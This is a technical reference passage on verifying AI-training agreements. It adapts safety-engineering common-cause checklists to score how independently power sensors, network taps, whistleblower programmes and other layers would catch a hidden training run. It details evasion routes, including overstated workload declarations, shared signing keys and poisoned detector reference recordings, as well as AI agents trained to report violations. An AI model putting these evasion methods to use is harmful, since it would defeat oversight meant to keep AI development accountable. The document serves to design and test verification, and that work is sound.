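Separate clusters would be easier to arrange than the other defences, because the verifier already owns the computers. Different teams could write the programs for taps and sensors, and neither program would need the other's results. However, separate clusters would also require a second secured facility and more staff with access to the host's secrets.

### Staff and the case for independence

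Baker and colleagues' case for independence is strongest for the personnel layers. An employee can report a violation without attestation, a working meter or the chip vendor's approval. The employee may also know things that no instrument can measure. For example, an engineer who disguised biological data knows what the data are, even though the disguise could pass every technical layer. The personnel layers may therefore work best on some of the routes where the technical layers fail together. Under Littlewood and Miller's theory, two such layers can jointly miss fewer violations than two independent layers would.

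Many people could report a large violation. Developers listed 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers, who might notice an undeclared data centre. An attack on the technical layers could also require hardware security specialists, a small community whose members often know each other. A verifier might be able to identify most of them and give them a chance to report.

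The programme can also protect employees who report something. The host would regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so the host could not tell who had made a report. An employee could compare the host's claims with what they know. The same false declaration that makes a tap's readings misleading might prompt an engineer to report it.

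Baker and colleagues add that the personnel layers protect the technical ones. Tampering with chips, taps or meters takes people, and each of them might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each accomplice has an independent 1% chance of reporting the violation. With 20 accomplices, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%. If the host needs another 30 people to defeat the taps and meters, it rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%. Adding technical layers would then make whistleblowing more likely, even though the layers share no equipment.

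This calculation treats the accomplices as independent, the same assumption that fails for redundant equipment. A host can choose people for their loyalty, watch them closely and tell each of them only what they need to know, so the whole team may stay silent for the same reason. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel layers is.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are especially closely linked because they draw on the same employees. A whistleblower chooses to speak, while an interviewee may reveal something by accident, so a loyal employee who lies badly could decline to report a violation but give it away in an interview. But both layers miss the violation if no employee the verifier can reach knows about it.

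National intelligence is the most independent layer in the table. It can work without the host's cooperation, using human sources, intercepted messages and computer intrusion. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. However, Baker and colleagues note that better security for AI systems could make them harder to spy on by computer, so a measure that strengthens the chip-based layer could weaken intelligence.

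Automation could also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, because a violation needs fewer people if AI agents do more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest training such agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A host could remove this training, but somebody would have to remove it, and that person could report it. With such agents, the whistleblower layer would depend less on hundreds of employees with different backgrounds and loyalties and more on copies of one AI model, which could all fail to report the same violation.

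## Rewriting the questions and the scoring rules

The IEC and UPM questions suit pressure transmitters and pumps, so a verifier would have to rewrite them for network taps and whistleblowers. The verifier could borrow ideas from two similar adaptations. Mälardalen University in Sweden and the train manufacturer Alstom extended the IEC table for railways, and Idaho National Laboratory and its university partners adapted Humphreys's scores to reactor software. Neither group has compared its values of β with recorded failures.

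### Seventy questions for railways

Alstom's engineers thought the β values in the IEC table were too high. Govardhan Rao explains that an inflated β can keep a design from reaching its safety integrity level.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues gathered questions from earlier methods, removed the duplicates and added 33 to IEC's 37. Most of the additions concern people or programmable controllers. For example, engineers must now check whether installers, inspectors and testers have had training in common-cause failures, and whether the channels run separately developed software.

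To avoid relying on IEC's unexplained points, the group used a simpler scheme, in which a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. Each of ten groups of questions gets a score of 1 if every answer is "yes", 5 if at least half are, and 10 otherwise. Then

β = (sum of the ten scores / 100) × β_max

where β_max is 10% for an industry with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. These limits come from a method that Hark and colleagues published for space launch vehicles in 2015, and they too are a matter of judgement.

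The scheme makes it easy to add questions, but it also means most answers matter little. With β_max at 10%, the first "no" among the 15 questions on separation raises β by 0.4 percentage points, and the next six change nothing. No single answer can raise β by more than 1.5 points, even in an industry with a poor safety culture, but the judgement about safety culture can triple the result.

An answer of "not applicable" counts the same as a "yes". If none of the 70 questions applied to a system, it would get the best possible score, a β of 1% in an industry with a strong safety culture. This would be a serious flaw in a checklist for verification layers, because questions about circuit boards and cables do not apply to a layer such as whistleblowers.

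Govardhan Rao and colleagues tried the method on a fictitious system that protects a plant from excess pressure. They answered only the questions on separation, four of them with "not applicable", and assumed half marks on the sensor questions in the other nine groups. This gave a β of 5.6%. They left comparisons with other methods to later work, and in 2026 Govardhan Rao still listed a pilot study as the next step. She also mentions a 2024 extension of the IEC table by Park and colleagues, but they took their values from nuclear failure records, so a field without such records can't do the same.

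### New weights for reactor software

Shorthill and colleagues kept Humphreys's eight subfactors but changed their weights. The next table shows how much the worst grade on each subfactor adds to β in the original hardware version and the software version.

| Subfactor | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 3.5% | 24.0% |
| Separation (input similarity for software) | 4.7% | 24.0% |
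| Understanding | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Analysis | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Operator interaction | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Safety culture | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Environmental control | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Tests | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| All eight | 30.0% | 99.9% |

The largest single contribution rises from 5.9% to 24%, so one bad answer matters more, though it still cannot bring β anywhere near 1.

Replacing separation with input similarity is the most useful change for verification layers. The analyst compares the number of separate input sources with the number of components and considers how much the inputs differ. Shorthill and colleagues applied this to a reactor's automatic shutdown system, in which eight processors run identical software. Each of the system's four divisions has two processors that share the division's sensors. The scores give a β of 0.43 for software failures that disable all eight processors and 0.57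 for those that disable one division's pair. Together these account for 99.7% of a processor's software failures. The corresponding hardware values are 0.045 and 0.123.

The results for the next stage of the system are less convincing. The processors there all run the same program on the same inputs, but the scores imply that 43% of their software failures affect only one processor. An input that triggers a defect in one copy should usually trigger it in every copy, so β should be close to 1.

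They did not check the weights against failures. They note that shared failures outnumber independent ones, as they had assumed for redundant computers with identical software, but they had chosen the weights to make that possible. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, which uses the same weights, calls them part of "a preliminary solution". In its analysis of the whole shutdown system, control rods that fail to drop account for over 95% of the failure probability, so even a large error in the software weights would probably have made little difference to the total.

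### Replacement questions for verification layers

The questions and scoring rules from here on are original to this reference. No verifier has used them, and the numbers in the examples are invented. The middle column of the table largely follows Govardhan Rao's account of the IEC headings.

| Old heading | What it guarded against | Replacement question |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | One local fault or accident that reaches both channels | Could one person with access to one room, circuit or enclosure stop or alter both layers' evidence? |
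| Diversity | The same weakness in two channels of similar design | Do both layers look for the same sign of this violation, or interpret it with the same algorithm, AI model or vendor's figures? |
| Complexity | Hidden faults in new or complicated equipment | Do both layers contain a part that only its vendor or the host can inspect? |
| Analysis | Shared causes that engineers could have found in designs or past failures | What did an outside team find when it tried to defeat both layers together? |
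| Procedures | One human error that staff repeat in every channel | Do the same people, instructions or reference instruments install, calibrate or repair both layers? |
| Training | Designers and maintainers who do not recognise common causes | Could one employer or government order, pay or frighten the people behind both layers into silence? |
| Environment | Heat, dust, vibration or interference beyond the tested range | Can the host create conditions in which both layers work less well, such as an unusual workload? |

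The question about training changes the most. Training helps when staff want the equipment to work but might make mistakes. A host's technicians may understand common causes well and have orders to exploit them, so who controls the technicians matters more than how well they are trained.

Some answers that improve a railway's score would be bad signs here. Govardhan Rao and colleagues give credit for strict government oversight and for an operator with more than ten years' experience with the system. If the host is a state, the overseeing government may have ordered the violation. An experienced operator also knows best where the instruments are weak.

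The verifier can drop the questions about over-voltage protection, conservatively rated components and the number of inputs per channel. These questions concern faults that usually stop a device from working. The verifier would notice such a fault, but a layer that misses something still appears to work. The question about the environment covers heat or interference that could shift both layers' readings without stopping either layer. Engineers can still use the IEC table for ordinary breakdowns of two meters of the same model.

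One further question, whether both layers' records have gaps at the same time or place, has no counterpart under the old headings. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that tracks the content of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its readings might have been incomplete, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Such a record can have a valid signature and still cover only the first part of a page. They therefore require every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. If a tap and a power meter both stop recording during the same maintenance work, a host could train a model in those hours without altering any evidence.

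### Scoring one violation route at a time

The verifier scores a pair of layers on one violation route and then repeats the procedure for the next route:

1. Answer the three gate questions below. If one has a bad answer, record the result it fixes and stop.
2. Use the replacement questions to list every other part that the layers share.
3. For each shared part, choose a low and a high value of γ_c, the probability that it makes both layers miss a violation on this route.
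4. For each layer, choose a low and a high value of q, the probability that it misses for reasons of its own.
5. Combine the values of γ_c into γ with the formula for shared parts. The joint miss probability is γ + (1 − γ)q₁q₂. Calculate it once with all the low values and once with all the high ones.
6. Report both results, the list of shared parts and every answer that is still unknown.

For the better layer, β = γ / (γ + (1 − γ)q), which rises with γ but falls as q rises. Anyone who also wants a range for β therefore has to combine the high values of γ_c with the low value of q to get its upper end.

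Each route needs its own score, partly because the host chooses the route and partly because the same shared part can be decisive on one route and irrelevant on another. A stolen signing key could help a host falsify the records of its declared chips, but it would not help the host hide a data centre full of undeclared chips from satellites.

### Three gates

A *gate* is a question for which a bad answer determines the result, regardless of the other answers. A sum of points cannot do this, because each item can add only a limited amount to β.

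| Gate | Bad answer | Result on this route |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | One theft would let the host forge both layers' evidence | β = 1, so the pair misses as often as its better layer |
| Evidence | The host can alter or replace both layers' evidence without leaving a trace | The pair misses every violation |
| Declaration | The violation relies on a false or misleading declaration that neither layer's observations could contradict | The pair misses every violation |

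The key has a gate because nobody can estimate the probability of its theft well. The host will try to steal the key, may succeed only once, and will not report its success. The remedy also requires little more than separate keys in separate devices if the verifier applies it before installation. Under the gate, the second layer earns no credit for redundancy. This does not mean assuming that the host already has the key, but the better layer's miss probability must still include the chance of theft.

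For the evidence gate, the verifier can use Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, which grades records by who could have altered them. The lowest grade is for the audited system's own account, and the next is for ordinary logs that its provider controls. An operator could rewrite either without detection. Higher grades require signed records with an outside witness, and then records produced by attested software. In their calculations, a regulator-appointed auditor that shares no technology with the audited system catches at least 86% of the faults that show up in ordinary logs. With only those logs, the same auditor catches none of the faults that require tamper-evident records to detect. That zero follows from an assumption, but an auditor probably could not do better with records that the operator has rewritten.

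A signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. A host that feeds a meter a false signal gets a valid signature on a false reading, so the verifier has to trace each layer's evidence back to the sensor. If the host can feed a false signal to only one layer, the pair passes the gate, but that layer has a q of 1 on the route.

The declaration gate covers cases such as disguised biological data, which neither a power meter nor a tap could reveal. A pair of layers that includes a whistleblower programme may pass, because an employee could contradict the declaration.

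### Probabilities for the remaining shared parts

It is easier to estimate γ_c by multiplying the probability that the cause arises by the probability that it then makes both layers miss. Suppose a technician has a 5% chance of miscalibrating the reference instrument for two layers, and the error then has a 40% chance of hiding a violation from both. For that part, γ_c is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02.

If the host's own electricians do the calibration, the host can cause the error whenever it likes, so the first probability should be 1, and γ_c rises to 0.40. This rule lets a verifier separate causes the host can trigger from those it has to wait for. Safety engineers do not need the rule, because a plant's operator has no wish to miscalibrate its transmitters.

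A shared power supply shows why the second probability matters too. The host can cut the power to both a tap and a meter, so the first probability is 1. If the verifier notices at once and the chips must stop until both devices work again, the second is close to 0. The same power supply would be dangerous if the agreement let the chips keep running.

The formula overstates γ when two parts fail through the same mechanism, so the verifier should count such parts as one. For example, identical tamper-evident cases on several instruments count as one part if the same trick opens them all.

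If a violation is hard for both methods to detect, the verifier should enter that difficulty as a separate item with its own γ_c. Tests on a pair of methods cannot separate its effect from that of the parts they share, but the pair's joint miss probability is the same either way.

### Missing answers and who supplies them

IEC withholds only a few points for a missing answer, and the Norwegian checklists treat it as an average defence. Either rule would reward a host for not disclosing a very bad answer.

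The verifier should therefore treat "unknown" as "shared", for ordinary parts and at the gates. This is stricter than Ghanem and Al-Bander's cap on the grade of an audit with undisclosed components. The verifier can also publish what the result would be if the host proved the part was separate, which gives the host a reason to disclose the part. "Not applicable" needs a written reason and earns no credit, and only removes the question from the list for that route.

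Govardhan Rao and colleagues recommend that designers, operators and safety engineers who know the system answer the questions. This is sensible in a plant, where these people want the right answer. In a verification regime, many of them work for the host, so they should provide documents, access and explanations, while the verifier writes the answers.

Ghanem and Al-Bander specify how an outsider could check each part of an audit. The outsider compares claims about who controls the auditor with contracts and payment records, compares the declared software with what is running, and regrades a sample of the records. A verifier could do much the same for vendors, keys and maintenance crews. The company that tracks public addresses also graded its own system on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, and its author conceded that a self-awarded grade is not independent.

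The same caution applies to the verifier, which owns the trusted clusters and may choose the AI models that analyse the evidence. A third party should therefore answer the questions about those clusters and models. The host should be able to see and contest every answer, because a verifier that wants more access has a motive to exaggerate β.

At least two teams should fill in the form separately, and the published range should cover all their values. The answers will also go out of date, so a verifier should score the pair again whenever a vendor, a maintenance crew or an analysis program changes. Govardhan Rao describes similar work by Rahimi and Rausand, who monitor the human and organisational factors that change β after a plant starts operating.

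### Objections to the rewritten checklist

One objection is that every γ_c is still somebody's opinion, so replacing 2 points with a probability of 0.02 could merely make a guess look more scientific.

The best reply is that a test can show a probability to be wrong, while no observation could show that different designers deserve 3 points instead of 2. If an analyst estimates that a calibration error hides a violation from both layers 40% of the time, the verifier can introduce such errors deliberately, stage violations and count how often both layers miss them. If 20 independent trials produce no joint misses, a probability above 14% is unlikely, because it would give that result less than 5% of the time. γ_c for that part should then be at most about 0.14, even with no data on how often technicians make the error.

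Tests of this size are practical for some instruments. The company that tracks public addresses has published 2,940 evaluations of its own checker, covering 60 cases and four kinds of fault. It included 60 clean records, none of which the checker flagged. Clean cases are essential because a layer that always raises an alarm never misses a violation. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to report false alarms together with detection rates, and a verifier should do the same for each value of q. The study does not give a β for AI auditors, let alone for taps and meters.

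A host could also satisfy a published checklist without making the layers independent, for example by storing two keys in one device or hiring two maintenance firms with the same owner. Questions about what one person or one theft could achieve are harder to satisfy this way than questions about whether documents exist. Two keys in one device still fail the gate if a single break-in yields both. The verifier can publish the questions but keep the timing and details of its tests secret. A host may still find a shared weakness that no question covers, but publication also lets an honest host correct shared parts before installation.

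Gates can be criticized for the opposite fault, being too severe. Suppose the host has a 2% chance of obtaining a shared key, and each layer misses 5% of violations for its own reasons. The formula for shared parts gives a joint miss probability of 0.022. The gate instead gives the better layer's own miss probability, 0.069, which is about three times as high. A gate could therefore give a useful second layer no credit because the layers share a key, even if that key is well protected.

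That is a drawback, but the 2% estimate for the chance of theft is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the true chance is 30%, the pair misses with probability 0.30, so the formula's answer is too low by a factor of 13 and the gate's by a factor of four. The gate also removes credit only on routes where the key matters, so the second layer still earns credit on other routes.

How strict the evidence gate is depends on the standard of proof. No verifier can prove that a powerful state is unable to alter a record without leaving a trace, so every pair of layers would fail a gate that required such proof. A workable standard is that an outside team, with an agreed amount of time and access, has tried to alter both layers' evidence and failed.

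The checklist should have few gates. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several ways of combining their three grades into one. Taking the lowest grade understated the worst-case protection in 23% of cases. Giving credit only to a perfect audit never overstated the protection, but understated it in 36% of cases and could not distinguish a poor audit from a good one. A checklist with twenty gates would have much the same defect.

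The amount of work is another limit. Three gates and eight questions for each of 15 pairs of layers on ten routes require 1,650 answers, though many, such as who owns a maintenance firm, will be the same on every route. The verifier can start with the routes where the best single layer is weakest, because a second layer matters most there.

Some verifiers may prefer to publish grades without any number. People tend to repeat a figure such as 0.03 and forget its range, and a negotiator could mistake it for a measured failure rate. Four grades would cover most of what a negotiator needs to know about a pair on a given route:

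- 0: the pair fails a gate.
- 1: the pair passes the gates, but an answer is unknown or the host can trigger a shared cause at will.
- 2: the layers share known parts, but the host cannot trigger their failure at will.
- 3: the verifier has searched for shared parts and found none.

Grades can put two designs in the wrong order. When Ghanem and Al-Bander compared audits with different overall grades, the higher-graded audit had worse protection in 5% of pairs and equal protection in another 24%. Similarly, a grade 2 pair with one very unreliable shared part could be worse than a grade 1 pair whose only unknown is minor. Grades also cannot show whether replacing a vendor would help more than replacing a meter.

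Until a verifier has tested some of the shared parts, it is more honest to publish only the grades and the list of shared and unknown parts. The ranges still help designers choose between two layouts, because an error that affects both equally does less harm to the comparison. Once staged violations have narrowed the largest values of γ_c, the verifier has better grounds for publishing the ranges too.

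## Scoring one pair of layers with the old and the rewritten checklist

Suppose a host trains a large model on declared chips but does not declare the training. The verifier has two layers in the data centre that might reveal it, analog power sensors and network taps between the servers. Each layer misses such a workload with probability 0.10, so if the layers were independent, both would miss it with probability 0.01.

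Every probability in this example is illustrative. For the power sensors, 0.10 is at least the right order of magnitude. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best hiding strategy let about 13% of training runs escape a power meter for a whole day. In small-scale training, that strategy took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. For the taps, 0.10 is a guess. According to Baker and colleagues, confirming from tapped data that a cluster ran only its declared code is an unsolved problem.

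### The IEC score

IEC's 1997 draft scores programmable sensors as logic if they are in the same building as the main logic system. This example puts the computers that analyse the readings in the data centre, so the points for logic apply. The installation is a careful one:

| Group | Answers that earn points | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate cables, circuit boards and cabinets | 7.0 | 3.0 |
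| Diversity and redundancy | Different electronic technologies; separate designers, testers and maintainers | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Complexity, design and experience | No cross-connection; surge protection; conservatively rated parts | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Assessment and feedback | Both reviews for common causes | 0 | 6.0 |
| Procedures | Root-cause investigations; staggered maintenance; no relocation of cables and other parts | 2.0 | 2.5 |
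| Competence and training | Trained designers and maintainers | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Environmental control | All three questions | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental testing | Tests to recognised standards | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Sum | | 40.5 | 36.0 |

The pair scores no points for five years' experience with the same hardware or for analysing field failures, because nobody has operated such layers. It still meets IEC's recommendation for balance across the groups, since its weakest group has 4.5 points and needs only 3.8.

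S is 40.5 + 36.0 = 76.5, which gives β = 1%. The joint miss probability is then

0.01 × 0.10 + (0.99 × 0.10)² = 0.011

Few of the answers affect this result. If one team had designed, tested and maintained both layers, S would fall to 70.5 and β would stay at 1%. With the points for sensors, the same installation would score 84.5, including 13 points for different sensing principles and electrical designs, which would give a β of 2% and a joint miss probability of 0.012. Even if every answer were "no", β would be 5% for logic and 10% for sensors, with joint miss probabilities of 0.014 and 0.018 respectively.

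None of the 39 questions covers whether both layers sign their records with the same key, whether the host controls the equipment, or whether both layers rely on the same declaration. Locked cabinets earn 3 points even if the host's guards can open them. A β of 1% may be reasonable for accidental hardware faults, but it is a misleading estimate of how often a dishonest host could get past both layers.

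### The rewritten score

The rewritten rules, which are original to this reference, begin with the three gates, and the pair passes all of them. The layers have separate signing keys, and an outside team has tried to alter both layers' evidence and failed. An undeclared workload would produce traffic and use power, so evidence from either layer could contradict the declaration.

The replacement questions then reveal three shared parts:

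| Shared part | How it could make both layers miss the workload | γ_c |
|---|---|---|
| The host's declaration | The host overstates its declared work, and the hidden workload accounts for the extra traffic and power | 0.03 |
| The analysis cluster | A fault in shared software clears both sets of readings | 0.01 |
| Mounting and power, which the host maintains | The host's technicians disturb both instruments without raising an alarm | 0.005 |

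The declaration has the highest value because neither layer measures declared and undeclared work separately. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and its implementation. The verifier therefore can't interpret a power reading without knowing what the chip was supposed to be doing. A tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it keeps only random samples. The verifier compares these with the declared code.

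Baker and colleagues describe several ways to overstate declared work. A host could claim to have run a workload more often than it did, or add calculations to its code that it never performs. It could also declare AI outputs that it predicted without running the full model. They consider the unused calculations the hardest to counter. Overstating the work also gives the host more room to hide other work. In the formula Kimpson and colleagues derive for power readings, the energy available for hidden work increases with the amount of declared work.

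The host can overstate its work at any time, so under the rule for causes the host can trigger, 0.03 is the chance that a deliberate attempt would fool both layers. That figure may well be too low for a capable host.

The three parts combine to give

γ = 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.0445

β = 0.0445 / 0.10 = 0.45

The rewritten procedure normally starts with each layer's own miss probability q, but here the total for each layer is already set at 0.10, so q follows from it:

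q = (0.10 − 0.0445) / (1 − 0.0445) = 0.058

joint miss = 0.0445 + 0.9555 × 0.058² = 0.048

This is more than four times the IEC result and higher than the 0.035 that UPM's maximum β would give. Of every 100 such workloads that the taps miss, the power sensors would catch 89 according to the IEC score but only 52 according to the rewritten one. The rewritten checklist's β is close to the 0.46 that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for AI reviewers from different vendors, but this is a coincidence and is not evidence for the invented inputs.

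Halving or doubling all three shared-part probabilities changes the result considerably:

| Shared-part probabilities | β | Both miss | Caught by the sensors, per 100 that the taps miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.22 | 0.029 | 71 |
| As estimated | 0.45 | 0.048 | 52 |
| Doubled | 0.88 | 0.088 | 12 |

An analyst who could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction therefore cannot say whether the second layer is useful or nearly worthless. The IEC result is still well below the bottom of the range. It would be justified only if the shared parts together made both layers miss just one violation in a thousand, about 45 times less often than estimated.

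Tripling the three values would raise γ to 0.13, which is impossible here because a layer cannot miss more violations through shared causes than it misses in total. An analyst who believed the higher values would have to conclude that each layer misses more than 10% of violations.

### Changing one thing at a time

An *independent workload record* is an account of the chips' work that does not come from the host's declaration. If the verifier uses one for either layer, an overstated declaration can mislead only the other. The table compares this with other changes to the pair, keeping each layer's miss probability at 0.10:

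| Change | β | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| Independent workload record | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| Separate analysis clusters | 0.35 | 0.039 |
| Separate mounting and power, outside the host's control | 0.40 | 0.043 |
| Both of the previous two | 0.30 | 0.035 |
| One signing key behind both layers' records | 1 | 0.10 |

The miss probabilities stay at 0.10 because the new record can also be wrong, though not in the same cases as the declaration. If the record were always right, the layer using it would miss less often, and the joint miss probability would be 0.020 instead of 0.022.

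A shared key triggers a gate, so the pair performs no better than one layer, and buying the workload record would not improve the score. The verifier should therefore make sure the keys are separate before spending money on anything else.

After that, the workload record is the best improvement to buy. It lowers the joint miss probability by 0.025, compared with 0.008 for separate clusters and 0.004 for separate mounting and power. Separate clusters would be better value only if the record cost more than about three times as much as they do. More accurate instruments would help little, since halving each layer's own misses would lower the joint miss probability only from 0.048 to 0.045.

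This order depends on the declaration having the largest γ_c. Halving or doubling all the values would not change the order, but overestimating one and underestimating another could. If the true values were 0.015 for the declaration and 0.02 for the cluster, separate clusters would reduce joint misses more than the record would. A verifier should therefore test these two estimates before committing to an expensive record.

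On the four-grade scale, the original pair gets grade 1 because the host can overstate its work or interfere with the power supply at will. Adding the workload record, the best single purchase, leaves the pair at grade 1 because the host still maintains the mounting and power. The pair would reach grade 2 only with both changes.

### Where an independent record could come from

One possible source is the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which would fingerprint all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If the data centre serves AI models to customers, the verifier could use the fingerprinted traffic to check how many requests the host had answered. It would need to check only a random sample of the records. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

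The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the design still needs testing. The gateway also records only what crosses the boundary, so its record would show no trace of a training run whose results stayed inside. If the verifier analysed the gateway's data on the same cluster as the other readings, the two layers would depend even more on that cluster. Taking the record from the taps already in the pair would be worse, because a fault in the taps could then distort the power sensors' results too.

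The verifier could instead make its own recordings of permitted work, as Kimpson did for a sensor on one AI chip. His detector used one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looked like and another to set its alarm threshold. With complete recordings, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It missed all 188 when the first set contained only one kind of permitted work and the second also included an idle chip, a mismatch that an honest oversight could cause. It raised no alarm on the declared work either, so nothing would have alerted the verifier to the problem.

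Deliberately corrupting the threshold recordings takes little effort. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings made the detector miss every five-second sample of one disguised training run. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test with a known training run would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends test workloads that resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work would. He also recommends recording over several sessions, because a detector based on a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

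If two layers relied on one set of reference recordings, γ_c would be close to the probability that the recordings are bad, since a bad set can hide almost everything. The verifier could reduce γ_c most by supervising the recording sessions and preventing the host from training during them.

### Other routes, false alarms and a test

The figure of 0.048 applies to only one violation route. If the host builds a secret data centre, both layers miss it because neither has instruments there. If the host trains on disguised biological data and declares the run, the pair fails the declaration gate. A host that knows this will prefer one of those routes, so 0.048 is not its overall chance of escaping detection.

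Even on this route, the list of shared causes may be incomplete. Adding a fourth item with a γ_c of 0.01, for workloads that produce little traffic and use power in a normal pattern, would raise the joint miss probability from 0.048 to 0.056.

The score also leaves out false alarms. A verifier that investigates whenever either layer raises an alarm has to investigate the false alarms of both. Kimpson's detector raised none during 28 minutes of declared AI use on the test day, but a test that short rules out only rates above about six an hour. A data centre with thousands of chips could not operate with several false alarms per chip every hour.

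Staged violations could show which score is more accurate. In 200 staged violations, the IEC score predicts about two joint misses and the rewritten score about ten. The people playing the host would have to overstate the declared work as skilfully as a real host would, or the test would make the pair look too good. A smaller test could examine the declaration alone. If the layers never both missed in 99 independent attempts with an overstated declaration, a γ_c above 0.03 would be unlikely. Supporting the IEC γ of 0.001 in the same way would take about 3,000 attempts.
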